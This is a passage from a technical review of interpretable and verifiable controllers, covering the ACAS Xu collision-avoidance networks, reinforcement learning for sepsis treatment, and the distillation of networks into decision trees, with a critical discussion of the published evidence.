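### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property 3 guarantees that the network will advise a turn in the stated conditions, but not that the turn will be in the right direction or soon enough to avoid a collision. The system also issues a new advisory every second, and a later one may counteract the first. Proving that an encounter is safe therefore requires a model of how both aircraft move. Engineers call this closed-loop verification, because each advisory changes the state that the network receives next.

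Bak and Tran attempted such a proof for the public networks. They defined a near-collision as any state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1,267,200 cells, using steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. They then worked backwards from each cell.

For a given last advisory, the equations of motion determine exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Bak and Tran rounded these earlier states to the same steps, ran the network on them, and kept only those in which the network issued that advisory. They repeated this, tracing the path back second by second. If no earlier states remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete encounter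 that ends in a near-collision.

The analysis assumes perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so if it fails under them, it is unlikely to be safe under worse conditions. The rounding could produce false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original, unrounded networks.

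Bak and Tran usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute of computing time. In one case, the own aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the two aircraft still passed within 310 feet of each other about a minute later. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented this.

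In a second, more worrying case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the own aircraft was already moving away from its path. The network kept ordering right turns until the aircraft was back in front of the intruder, which caused a near-collision that would not have happened without the system. The usual measure of these systems compares the number of near-collisions with and without them, so it can hide such cases if the system prevents enough other near-collisions.

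In a third case, which lasted 159 seconds, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder changed from −180 degrees to 180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

Most of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they were able to prove safety, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the original ones. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a near-collision when using the original networks.

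Random simulation alone would have been misleading about the speeds at which near-collisions can occur. In encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions in every 1.5 million simulations. Even after 150 million simulations, the own aircraft never flew faster than 453 feet per second in any near-collision. By working backwards, they found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

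Bak and Tran call the compression unsafe in their title, but they did not test the original table in the same way, so we cannot tell how much of the danger comes from compression. A table with the same range limit might also respond too late to the fast intruder in the first case. The jump at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks, since a table's entries at the two ends can be identical. The method would work on a table, because it only requires the advisory for each rounded state. *Reluplex* cites an earlier formal analysis of an ACAS X table, but that analysis looked for regions where collisions cannot occur.

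### Rounding the inputs

Bak and Tran rounded states to make the analysis possible. Jia and Rinard propose rounding them in flight as well. Their controller rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value before passing it to the network, so the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. An engineer can then verify any property of a single advisory by running the network on all the relevant inputs.

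The owners of the original training data withheld it for regulatory reasons, so two new networks were trained on a modified open-source table, for one previous advisory and one value of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 states. Running the smaller network on every state took 0.38 seconds on one processor core, and running the larger one took 0.87 seconds.

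A conventional verifier called ReluVal needed 0.6 seconds to check one of the ten properties on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. With rounded inputs, the property covered only 60 states, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. The method also avoids rounding errors in a verifier's arithmetic, because it can run the same code that the aircraft will use.

The drawback is that the network no longer blends scores between grid points. Such blending is probably why Julian and colleagues' network outperformed their table. Jia and Rinard consider the loss acceptable because the table-based system also used the nearest grid point and performed well in simulation. They did not test their own rounded networks in simulated encounters.

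Enumeration is also practical only with few variables. At the speed of the smaller network, enumerating the roughly 450 million states in the newer ACAS Xu tables would take under four minutes. Doing the same for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot with 17 variables, would take about 1,400 years, even with only ten bins per variable.

### A diagram that reproduces every advisory

A controller that rounds its inputs does not need a network. Boniol and colleagues replaced each of the five ACAS Xu tables with a binary decision diagram, which stores the advisory for every listed state without error.

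A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree in which each test examines one bit, except that branches leading to the same result share nodes. Suppose the output should be 1 when y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. A full decision tree that tests x, y and z in turn has seven test nodes. A diagram can test y first and stop if y is 0. Otherwise it tests x, and it tests z only if x is 0, so it needs only three test nodes.

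Boniol and colleagues wrote each encounter state as 30 bits. They numbered the grid values with a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by one bit, so that neighbouring states with the same advisory would be more likely to share nodes. The number of nodes also depends heavily on the order in which the bits are tested. For the table used after a strong right turn, their first ordering produced 902,180 nodes, and software that searches for better orderings reduced this to 483,638.

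The compiled diagrams are between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total, while each table is 944 MB. The diagrams are smaller partly because they store only the best advisory, while the tables store a score for every advisory. The networks are smaller still, at about 0.5 MB per table, but they do not reproduce the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of program code and checked the result against every table entry.

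On a desktop computer, the diagram took an average of 0.45 microseconds to find an advisory, compared with 1.6 for the networks and 123 for the table. On four small computers of the kind that might fly on an unmanned aircraft, the diagram averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks averaged 72 to 514. Some single lookups took much longer, up to 5.8 milliseconds. On a programmable chip, no lookup took more than 2.2 microseconds.

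To check a property, engineers build a second diagram for the states that the property covers and combine it with the first. If the combined diagram contains no state with a forbidden advisory, the property holds. Otherwise, any such state is a counterexample.

Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from *Reluplex* on the newer tables. Six held for every previous advisory they applied to, including property 8, which had failed on a network. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed for two or three of the five previous advisories, and the counterexamples were actual entries in the tables. They concluded that several properties proved on the networks are false for the tables, which leaves open whether the networks or the tables should count as correct.

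Their results support a weaker conclusion. Katz and colleagues stated properties 5 and 7 only for encounters with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, and both properties hold in the table for that advisory. Property 2 had already failed on 35 of 36 networks. That leaves property 1, which limits a cost, but the diagrams do not store costs, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they checked properties 1 and 2. The tables are also newer than the ones behind the networks, so even a real difference might reflect a change in the design.

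Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, that a slower intruder approaching from behind should never trigger a turn, and it held in all five tables. This property compares the speeds of the two aircraft. Reluplex can also check it, because Reluplex accepts any linear condition on the inputs, although they present such comparisons between two variables as an advantage over network verifiers. The property does not cover Bak and Tran's second near-collision, in which the intruder behind was almost ten times as fast as the own aircraft. Like the other ten, it concerns a single advisory, and Boniol and colleagues did not attempt a closed-loop proof.

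### Missing scores and half a million nodes

ACAS Xu needs the scores when its sensors leave several states possible. Lower scores are better. Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 10 and "weak left" scores 12. In the second, they score 100 and 15. Each advisory is best in one state, so the advisories alone produce a tie. The average score is 55 for "clear of conflict" and 13.5 for "weak left", which clearly favours the turn. A diagram that contains only advisories lacks the scores needed for this calculation.

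The diagrams cannot combine the costs for several intruders either, and Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that they handle only one intruder at a time. They estimate that adding the cost of the best advisory would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The diagrams reproduce the table's advisories exactly, but they therefore could not replace the table in the system that Julian and colleagues described in 2018.

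The diagrams are also hard to read. Each path tests at most 30 bits of the state, so a person could trace a single decision by hand, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's sense. The whole controller is not simulatable, because nobody could take in 483,638 nodes. Many of the tests also have no simple meaning, because a low-order bit of the direction to the intruder is 1 in many separate sectors around the aircraft.

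The search placed the bits for τ near the end of the ordering, which Boniol and colleagues interpret as a sign that τ influences the advisory less than the other variables do. Engineers otherwise learn about the diagram mostly by asking precise questions and letting software answer them. This works well for the risks they have thought of, but it would not have led them to ask about a turn back into an intruder's path unless someone had already suspected one.

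### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its approach in a series of concept papers, and divides applications into levels of increasing autonomy. According to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025), the first usable guidance appeared in December 2021 and covered Level 1, and a draft in February 2023 added Level 2. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) dates the second issue of the concept paper, for Levels 1 and 2, to March 2024. The cross-regional review gives 2028 as the planned date for guidance on Level 3, in which machines act with no human intervention. An unmanned aircraft that followed ACAS Xu's advisories without any human control would seem to belong in Level 3.

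Christensen and colleagues describe the W-shaped development process that EASA proposes. Aviation engineers normally follow a V-shaped process, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. The W-shaped process adds separate steps for training a model and verifying how it learned. It begins with a description of how and where the system will operate. While Christensen and colleagues were preparing their 2026 paper, EASA released a proposed third issue that extends the scope from machine learning to artificial intelligence in general.

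The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, have also jointly drafted an industry standard, ED-324, which sets out a process for developing and certifying safety-related aviation products that use AI. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists it as open for consultation in 2025.

In May 2024, NASA published recommendations on the evidence and process needed to certify aerospace systems with learned components. These recommendations do not bind the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft in the United States.

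EASA's wider scope does not by itself show that its guidance covers reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks are a poor test of whether it does, because they learned from a finished table rather than by trial and error.

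## Sepsis treatment: patient groups in a table or a network over the patient record

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Besides antibiotics, many patients need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors have traditionally given fluids until they brought no further improvement, then added vasopressors if blood pressure was still too low. The right balance between the two is disputed. In septic shock, where fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, more than 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

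Doctors treating sepsis choose doses every few hours and don't learn the final outcome until much later, so the problem seems well suited to reinforcement learning. Researchers have trained and tested these controllers on records of what doctors did, because a learner cannot ethically experiment with doses on patients and the course of sepsis, unlike the flight of two aircraft, does not follow known equations.

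### Sorting patients into 750 groups

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a controller that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.

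Dividing each of the 48 variables into bins would make the value table far too large, so Komorowski and colleagues used k-means clustering instead. This method places centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps. Each of the 750 clusters became one state. For each of the two drugs, they defined five dose levels (none, and four ranges that each covered a quarter of the doses given), which makes 25 possible actions.

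They then estimated transition probabilities from patient counts. If 40 patients in a cluster received a certain dose and 10 of them were in cluster 12 four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.25. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the controller would choose only among fairly common treatments. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They then used policy iteration, which computes the values of the current controller, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is a value table with at most 18,750 entries.

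A doctor can look up a patient's cluster, compare the values of the available doses, and check how many earlier patients received each one. The cluster itself is much harder to interpret, because its centre is a list of 48 averages. Two patients in the same cluster may also differ in the measurement that matters most. If every variable is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a difference of two standard deviations in blood pressure adds 4 to the squared distance between two patients. A difference of only half a standard deviation in each of the other 47 variables adds 11.75. The clustering can therefore put a patient with dangerously low blood pressure in the same group as one with normal pressure, and both then get the same recommended dose.

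### A network over the whole record

A year earlier, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this loss of information in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values from the same kind of target as Q-learning, on 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III. The network takes the patient's measurements directly and computes a value for each of 25 doses.

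The network's design addresses some of the problems with basing estimates on other estimates. A second copy of the network supplies the targets and is updated only occasionally, so the targets do not shift with every correction. The main network selects the best next action and the copy estimates its value, which reduces overestimation. The network also calculates separately how well the patient is doing and how much each dose would help.

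The network can give different advice to two patients whom the clustering would treat as identical. But it has two hidden layers of 128 units, so each recommendation takes more than 22,000 multiplications, and the output does not include how many similar patients it is based on. Both the network and the table use four-hour averages or totals, so if a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within one step, neither receives a record of the collapse.

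Raghu and colleagues estimated that their controller could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7%. A second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), warns that such estimates may be unreliable. It compares the network's doses with those that doctors gave, and groups patients by their SOFA score, which measures organ failure from 0 to 24. Mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the network's among patients with scores of 5 to 15, but not among those with scores above 15. The network had few patients with such high scores to learn from, and Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on it for them.

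Both teams called their controllers clinically interpretable. Raghu and colleagues meant that the pattern of doses made medical sense, since the network, like the doctors, used vasopressors sparingly. Neither team meant that a person could follow the calculation. The AI Clinician, by contrast, would have given vasopressors 30% of the time in a second group of patients, who received them 17% of the time. The two studies used different rewards and test patients, so this contrast is not evidence about tables and networks in general, but it does suggest that a plausible pattern of doses is weak evidence that a controller is right.

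### Scoring a controller that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a controller would perform from records of decisions that somebody else made. A common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new controller would have chosen. The weight of patient i is a product over all the decisions t in that patient's record:

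wᵢ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing dose a in state s. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the weighted estimate of the new controller's value is:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose there are ten patients with three decisions each, and doctors choose the recommended dose 30% of the time and one alternative 70% of the time. If a controller always chose the recommended dose, any patient with even one mismatch between the doctor's dose and the recommended one would get a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore let their controller deviate 1% of the time for evaluation. With the same adjustment here, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.3 = 3.3, and each mismatch by 0.01/0.7, or about 0.014.

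| Number of patients | Doses that matched | Weight per patient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 35.9 | Survived (+100) |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.16 | Died (−100) |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.0007 | Survived (+100) |

The doctors' average reward is 20, because six of the ten patients survived. The estimate for the new controller is 97, but one patient accounts for 98% of the weight. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been −100.

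Longer records make the problem worse. The AI Clinician's patients had an average of about 14 steps. If doctors agreed with the controller half the time, only one patient in 16,384 would match it at all 14 steps. On that assumption, probably none of the 3,417 admissions that Komorowski and colleagues held back for validation would match completely, and the estimate would depend on the few patients with the fewest mismatches.

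The formula also requires the doctors' probabilities, which researchers have to estimate, and it corrects only for differences that are in the record. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so if the record does not fully capture how sick someone is, treatment will appear to cause deaths. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that an evaluation of this kind could make never treating patients look like a good policy.

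Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, used sepsis as their main example of these difficulties in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey that draws on their work, gives two reasons why the estimates may be unreliable: rewards are rare, and learned controllers often act very differently from physicians. In 2019, Gottesman and others, again including the AI Clinician's developers, published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare.

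### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician scored well on this kind of test. In 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. But Komorowski and colleagues had built 500 versions of their model and had also scored a controller that never gave any drugs. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted from the published results that this controller outscored the doctors in most versions.

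Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for the no-drug controller uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in this way, since it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the controller had mostly learned to do nothing, but they also concede that the method can give a dangerous controller a high score. The patients who count most in the AI Clinician's own estimate are those whose doctors happened to treat them as it recommended, and they may have been easier to save for reasons missing from the record.

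Jeter and colleagues also claimed that the controller could learn to avoid being penalised for bad outcomes by disagreeing with doctors in hard cases, because those cases then get almost no weight. The AI Clinician could not have learned this directly, because its training did not use importance sampling. However, Komorowski and colleagues chose the best of their 500 versions by its importance-sampling score, which could have favoured a version that happened to benefit from the flaw. Testing that version on records from other hospitals guards against a lucky choice, but not against a bias that affects both sets of records.

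The reply reported two further checks. In the first, 22.47% of simulated patients died when treated as the doctors had treated them, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. This confirms that the 750-state model reproduces average outcomes under the usual treatment, but not that it predicts the effect of changing it. In the second check, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, the evidence for the recommendation came from at most 5% of decisions.

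Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the controller and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target of 65 mmHg for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is poor evidence against the original, because they used one-hour steps and only patients who received both drugs. Their objection to four-hour steps is stronger. If a patient's pressure falls and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the average for that step may look normal. The controller may then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and described it as a compromise with the available data.

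They also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Komorowski and colleagues had trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict when doctors gave each drug and when the AI Clinician recommended it, then listed the variables that contributed most to the predictions. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a list does not explain any individual dose, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed in their reply. The AI Clinician was a table, in principle the most readable kind of controller, but its designers still needed a second model to describe what it did.

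### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS). Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may add a second, vasopressin. The study used reinforcement learning to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose.

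Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did. Under importance sampling, the rule scored an estimated 31 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule.

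This is a much broader external test than most learned controllers get, but the result depends on choices in the analysis. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, with equal weights for the parts of the reward, or with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain away the main result if it raised both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule by more than about 45%. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

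Kalimouttou and colleagues explained the rule with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs according to how much each one contributed. The four most important inputs were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. The list is reassuring because doctors already watch all four, but it does not show at what levels to start the drug. Doctors could apply a simple threshold by hand, such as starting when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, but the three thresholds tested were all associated with higher mortality than the doctors' actual decisions. This is only weak evidence for a trade-off between readability and performance, because nobody had optimised the thresholds on the training data. A short decision tree trained on the same records would have been a fairer comparison.

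Doctors who commented on OVISS mostly wanted better evidence about outcomes. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care director, who did not think OVISS showed that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Jason Lesnick, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, found it interesting but would not change his practice without more high-quality data. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

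### What doctors do with the advice

A doctor cannot easily learn from experience whether to trust such a controller, because some patients die despite the right treatment and others survive the wrong one. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of treatment on an individual's outcome as largely unknowable. Researchers have looked for other things a doctor could check. In *Trajectory Inspection*, clinicians examine the course the model predicts for a patient under the new treatment. *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (2022) looks for a controller that outperforms current practice but uses all but one or two variables in the same way, so that doctors have only a small change to evaluate.

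*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tests how doctors respond to AI advice of uneven quality. In the system it uses, a neural network condenses the patient record. The system then finds the most similar earlier patients and uses their outcomes to estimate mortality under 12 treatment plans.

The system scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the doctors overall, based on importance sampling on 6,928 patients. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. Like the collision-avoidance networks, the system performed well on average but worse in cases where advice would be most useful.

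Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the system, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

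The physicians therefore did much better than the advice they received. When the advice was poor, those who chose a dose close to the recommended one were far more likely to reach an optimal treatment than those who chose a very different one. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians chose the exact treatment recommended more often than they would have without the advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was bad.

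## Benchmark control tasks: distilling a network into a tree or a formula

On simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft, researchers can run any controller as often as they like and add up its reward, so they can measure directly how much reward they lose by using a readable one. They cannot do the same for sepsis treatment, because they would have to let an untested controller treat thousands of patients to see how many survive. Most studies on simulated tasks start from a trained network, the teacher, and distil it into a student, which may be a decision tree, a linear formula or a much smaller network.

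### Why a copied controller drifts

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The researcher runs the teacher, records each state and the action the teacher took there, and fits the student to predict the action from the state.

The student's own actions determine which states it reaches, so a mistake can lead it to states that the teacher's records don't cover. Suppose a tree balancing a pole pushes the wrong way once, and the pole leans further than it ever did under the teacher. The tree was trained on no similar state, so its next action may well be wrong too, making the pole lean even further.

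Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly a student's mistakes can compound. Suppose the student picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, and a run lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later states, we would expect εT mistakes per run. In the worst case we would expect as many as εT², because at each step the student has a chance ε of leaving the familiar states, and may then get every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is up to 10 instead of 0.1.

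Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, report that their best controllers for the pole task reached the maximum score of 500, but a tree fitted to recorded actions from the best of them averaged 66. This looks like drift, but they did not test whether drift was the cause.

### Labelling the student's own states

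Ross and colleagues addressed this problem with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which begins with behaviour cloning. The student then controls the task while the researcher records the states it reaches, and the teacher network computes the action it would have taken in each. The researcher adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new student to all of them. After several rounds, the researcher keeps the student that does best in a validation test. In the pole example, the training data now include steep leans, each with the push the teacher would have used to recover.

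With enough rounds, the student's total reward per run falls short of the teacher's by at most about uεT plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error rate that the chosen type of student can reach on the collected states, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the run length T. If one wrong push can end the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning.

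DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on request. A trained network can do this with little compute, whereas hospital records contain only the doses that doctors gave. The quality of the labels also depends on how well the teacher generalises, since the student may reach states that were rare in the teacher's training.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also uses the teacher's action values. VIPER gives each recorded state s the weight

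w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the state under the teacher's control and the minimum is over all actions a. The weight is what it would cost to take the worst action once and then follow the teacher.

Suppose the records contain two kinds of state:

| State | Q, push left | Q, push right | Teacher's action | Weight | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole nearly upright | 100 | 98 | Left | 2 | 9 |
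| Pole falling to the right | 10 | 100 | Right | 90 | 1 |

If the tree is too small to tell the two states apart, it has to push the same way in both. Pushing left agrees with the teacher in nine records out of ten, so DAgger's tree pushes left and drops the pole. VIPER resamples the training set, choosing each record with probability proportional to its weight. The nine upright records have a total weight of 18 and the single falling record has a weight of 90, so the falling state makes up about 83% of the new set and VIPER's tree pushes right. It disagrees with the teacher in nine of the original ten records, but each of those has a weight of only 2, compared with 90 for the falling record.

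The weight equals the value lost by a mistake when there are only two actions, but it can overstate that loss when there are more, because a state gets a high weight even if no reasonable student policy would take the disastrous action. The weights also rely on the teacher's value estimates, which may be wrong.

Bastani and colleagues proved that this weighting gives a better guarantee than DAgger's, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which trees do not have. In practice, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on the pole task, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong with symbolic variables in place of pixels. A tree with hundreds of nodes is too large for a person to understand, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could verify.

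In the toy game, a ball bounces around a frictionless box, and the controller loses if the ball reaches the bottom anywhere but on the paddle. Bastani and colleagues reasoned that the tree never loses if a ball that starts in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, because the same guarantee applies again after each return. Standard software can search for a counterexample because each leaf of the tree gives a single action for a whole region of states, so the motion within a region follows a linear equation.

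The search found a starting state from which the tree lost. Lengthening the paddle slightly fixed this, so the proof applies to a slightly easier game. The proof covers whole games, just as Bak and Tran's analysis covered whole aircraft encounters, and both need a model of the motion. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they verified only robustness there, meaning that small changes to the state leave the action unchanged.

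### Forty thousand small controllers

Kohler and colleagues applied these methods on a much larger scale. They took trained networks from a public collection for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games described by the objects on the screen. They distilled each network into 15 kinds of student: a linear model, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four small networks. Repeated runs with different methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 controllers, including about 35,000 for classic control but only about 400 for Atari.

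Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the classic problems and the robots. Students almost always matched their teachers on the classic problems, but on average they did worse than them on the robots and the Atari games.

Kohler and colleagues used two proxies for simulatability to compare readability without asking people. The time a computer needs to choose one action represents the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole controller.

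Neither measurement is very informative if the controllers use different software. A library can compute a whole layer of a network in one optimised operation, so its running time depends more on the programmers' skill than on the number of calculations. When Kohler and colleagues measured controllers in their original form, those of the same kind gave almost the same readings however many parameters they had. They therefore rewrote every controller in plain Python, with each calculation written out and no loops or array operations, and ran them all on the same type of processor. The three formulas for the underpowered car come from one of these programs.

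Running time and program size can rank the same controllers differently. A balanced tree with 127 tests uses only seven of them to choose an action, but its program contains all 127. A network with eight inputs, two layers of four units and four outputs needs 64 multiplications per action, but its program contains only 12 weighted sums. In Kohler and colleagues' measurements, trees were easier to read than networks when judged by running time, but when judged by program size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's point about deep trees and compact networks.

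The best compromise between reward and readability depended on the task:

| Task | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | A small network gave the best compromise |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | Some fairly simple controllers solved it |
| Pong | 20 | A tree gave the best compromise |
| Seaquest | 180 | No distilled controller solved it |

On LunarLander, controllers could be simpler, up to a point, without losing reward. On Pong, only controllers below a certain complexity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues take this as a sign that simplicity can help generalisation. But they trained and tested the controllers on the same game, so the result does not show how a simple controller would perform if the game changed.

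The failure on Seaquest is evidence that distillation becomes harder with many variables, but it is weaker evidence that no readable controller for the game exists, because the largest trees were limited to 256 leaves, the whole Atari experiment was small, and every student learned by imitation. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a random search found linear controllers that solved simulated robot tasks. They also fitted a model to predict readability from features of the task, and the number of state variables was the most important predictor by both measures. The exact importance scores deserve little confidence because there were only 16 tasks.

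Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a verifier took to prove properties of the small networks. They counted only properties that held, since the aim is to prove, for example, that a lander will not crash. Verification time rose roughly exponentially with the networks' size and running time, so these two proxies also indicate how hard a network is to verify.

### Checking the stand-ins against people

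Kohler and colleagues defend their stand-ins partly by noting that user studies had also found trees easier to understand than equations. Those studies mostly concerned prediction, but Silva and colleagues ran one with controllers for the pole task. They gave 15 people a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules) and a simplified network. The participants worked out what each controller would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

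The participants were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both significantly higher. The gap would probably have been larger with an unsimplified network. Silva and colleagues had removed the activation functions and reduced each weight to one of two values to make the arithmetic bearable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

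This supports running time as a stand-in, at least for ranking trees above networks on a single decision. It does not test program size, because participants did not have to describe a controller's overall strategy or predict a whole run. The study also used only one controller of each kind, so it does not show whether people find a tiny network easier than a tree with 100 tests, a case where the two stand-ins give different rankings. Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, but not how many of the participants' answers were correct.

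### Training the tree directly

A student can also use up its limited size on distinctions that don't affect reward. If several actions are equally good in a state, the teacher's choice among them may follow no simple pattern, and a tree that imitates the teacher needs extra tests to reproduce it. VIPER's weights don't always prevent this, because a state with two equally good actions and a disastrous third gets a high weight, and the tree still has to copy the teacher's arbitrary choice between the good ones. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the more general point that distilled trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well.

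Mansour and colleagues proved that a shallow tree can be optimal in a maze. Distillation might not find such a tree, because a teacher can reach the goal just as quickly by routes that are much harder to describe.

One alternative is to train the tree on reward from the start. An ordinary tree is hard to train gradually because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect but occasionally changes an action completely. Silva and colleagues used soft trees, in which each test sends a state partly down both branches, in proportions that vary smoothly with a weighted sum of the variables. Training can then adjust the whole tree in small steps, as with a network. After training, they made the tree readable by reducing each test to its most heavily weighted variable and a sharp threshold.

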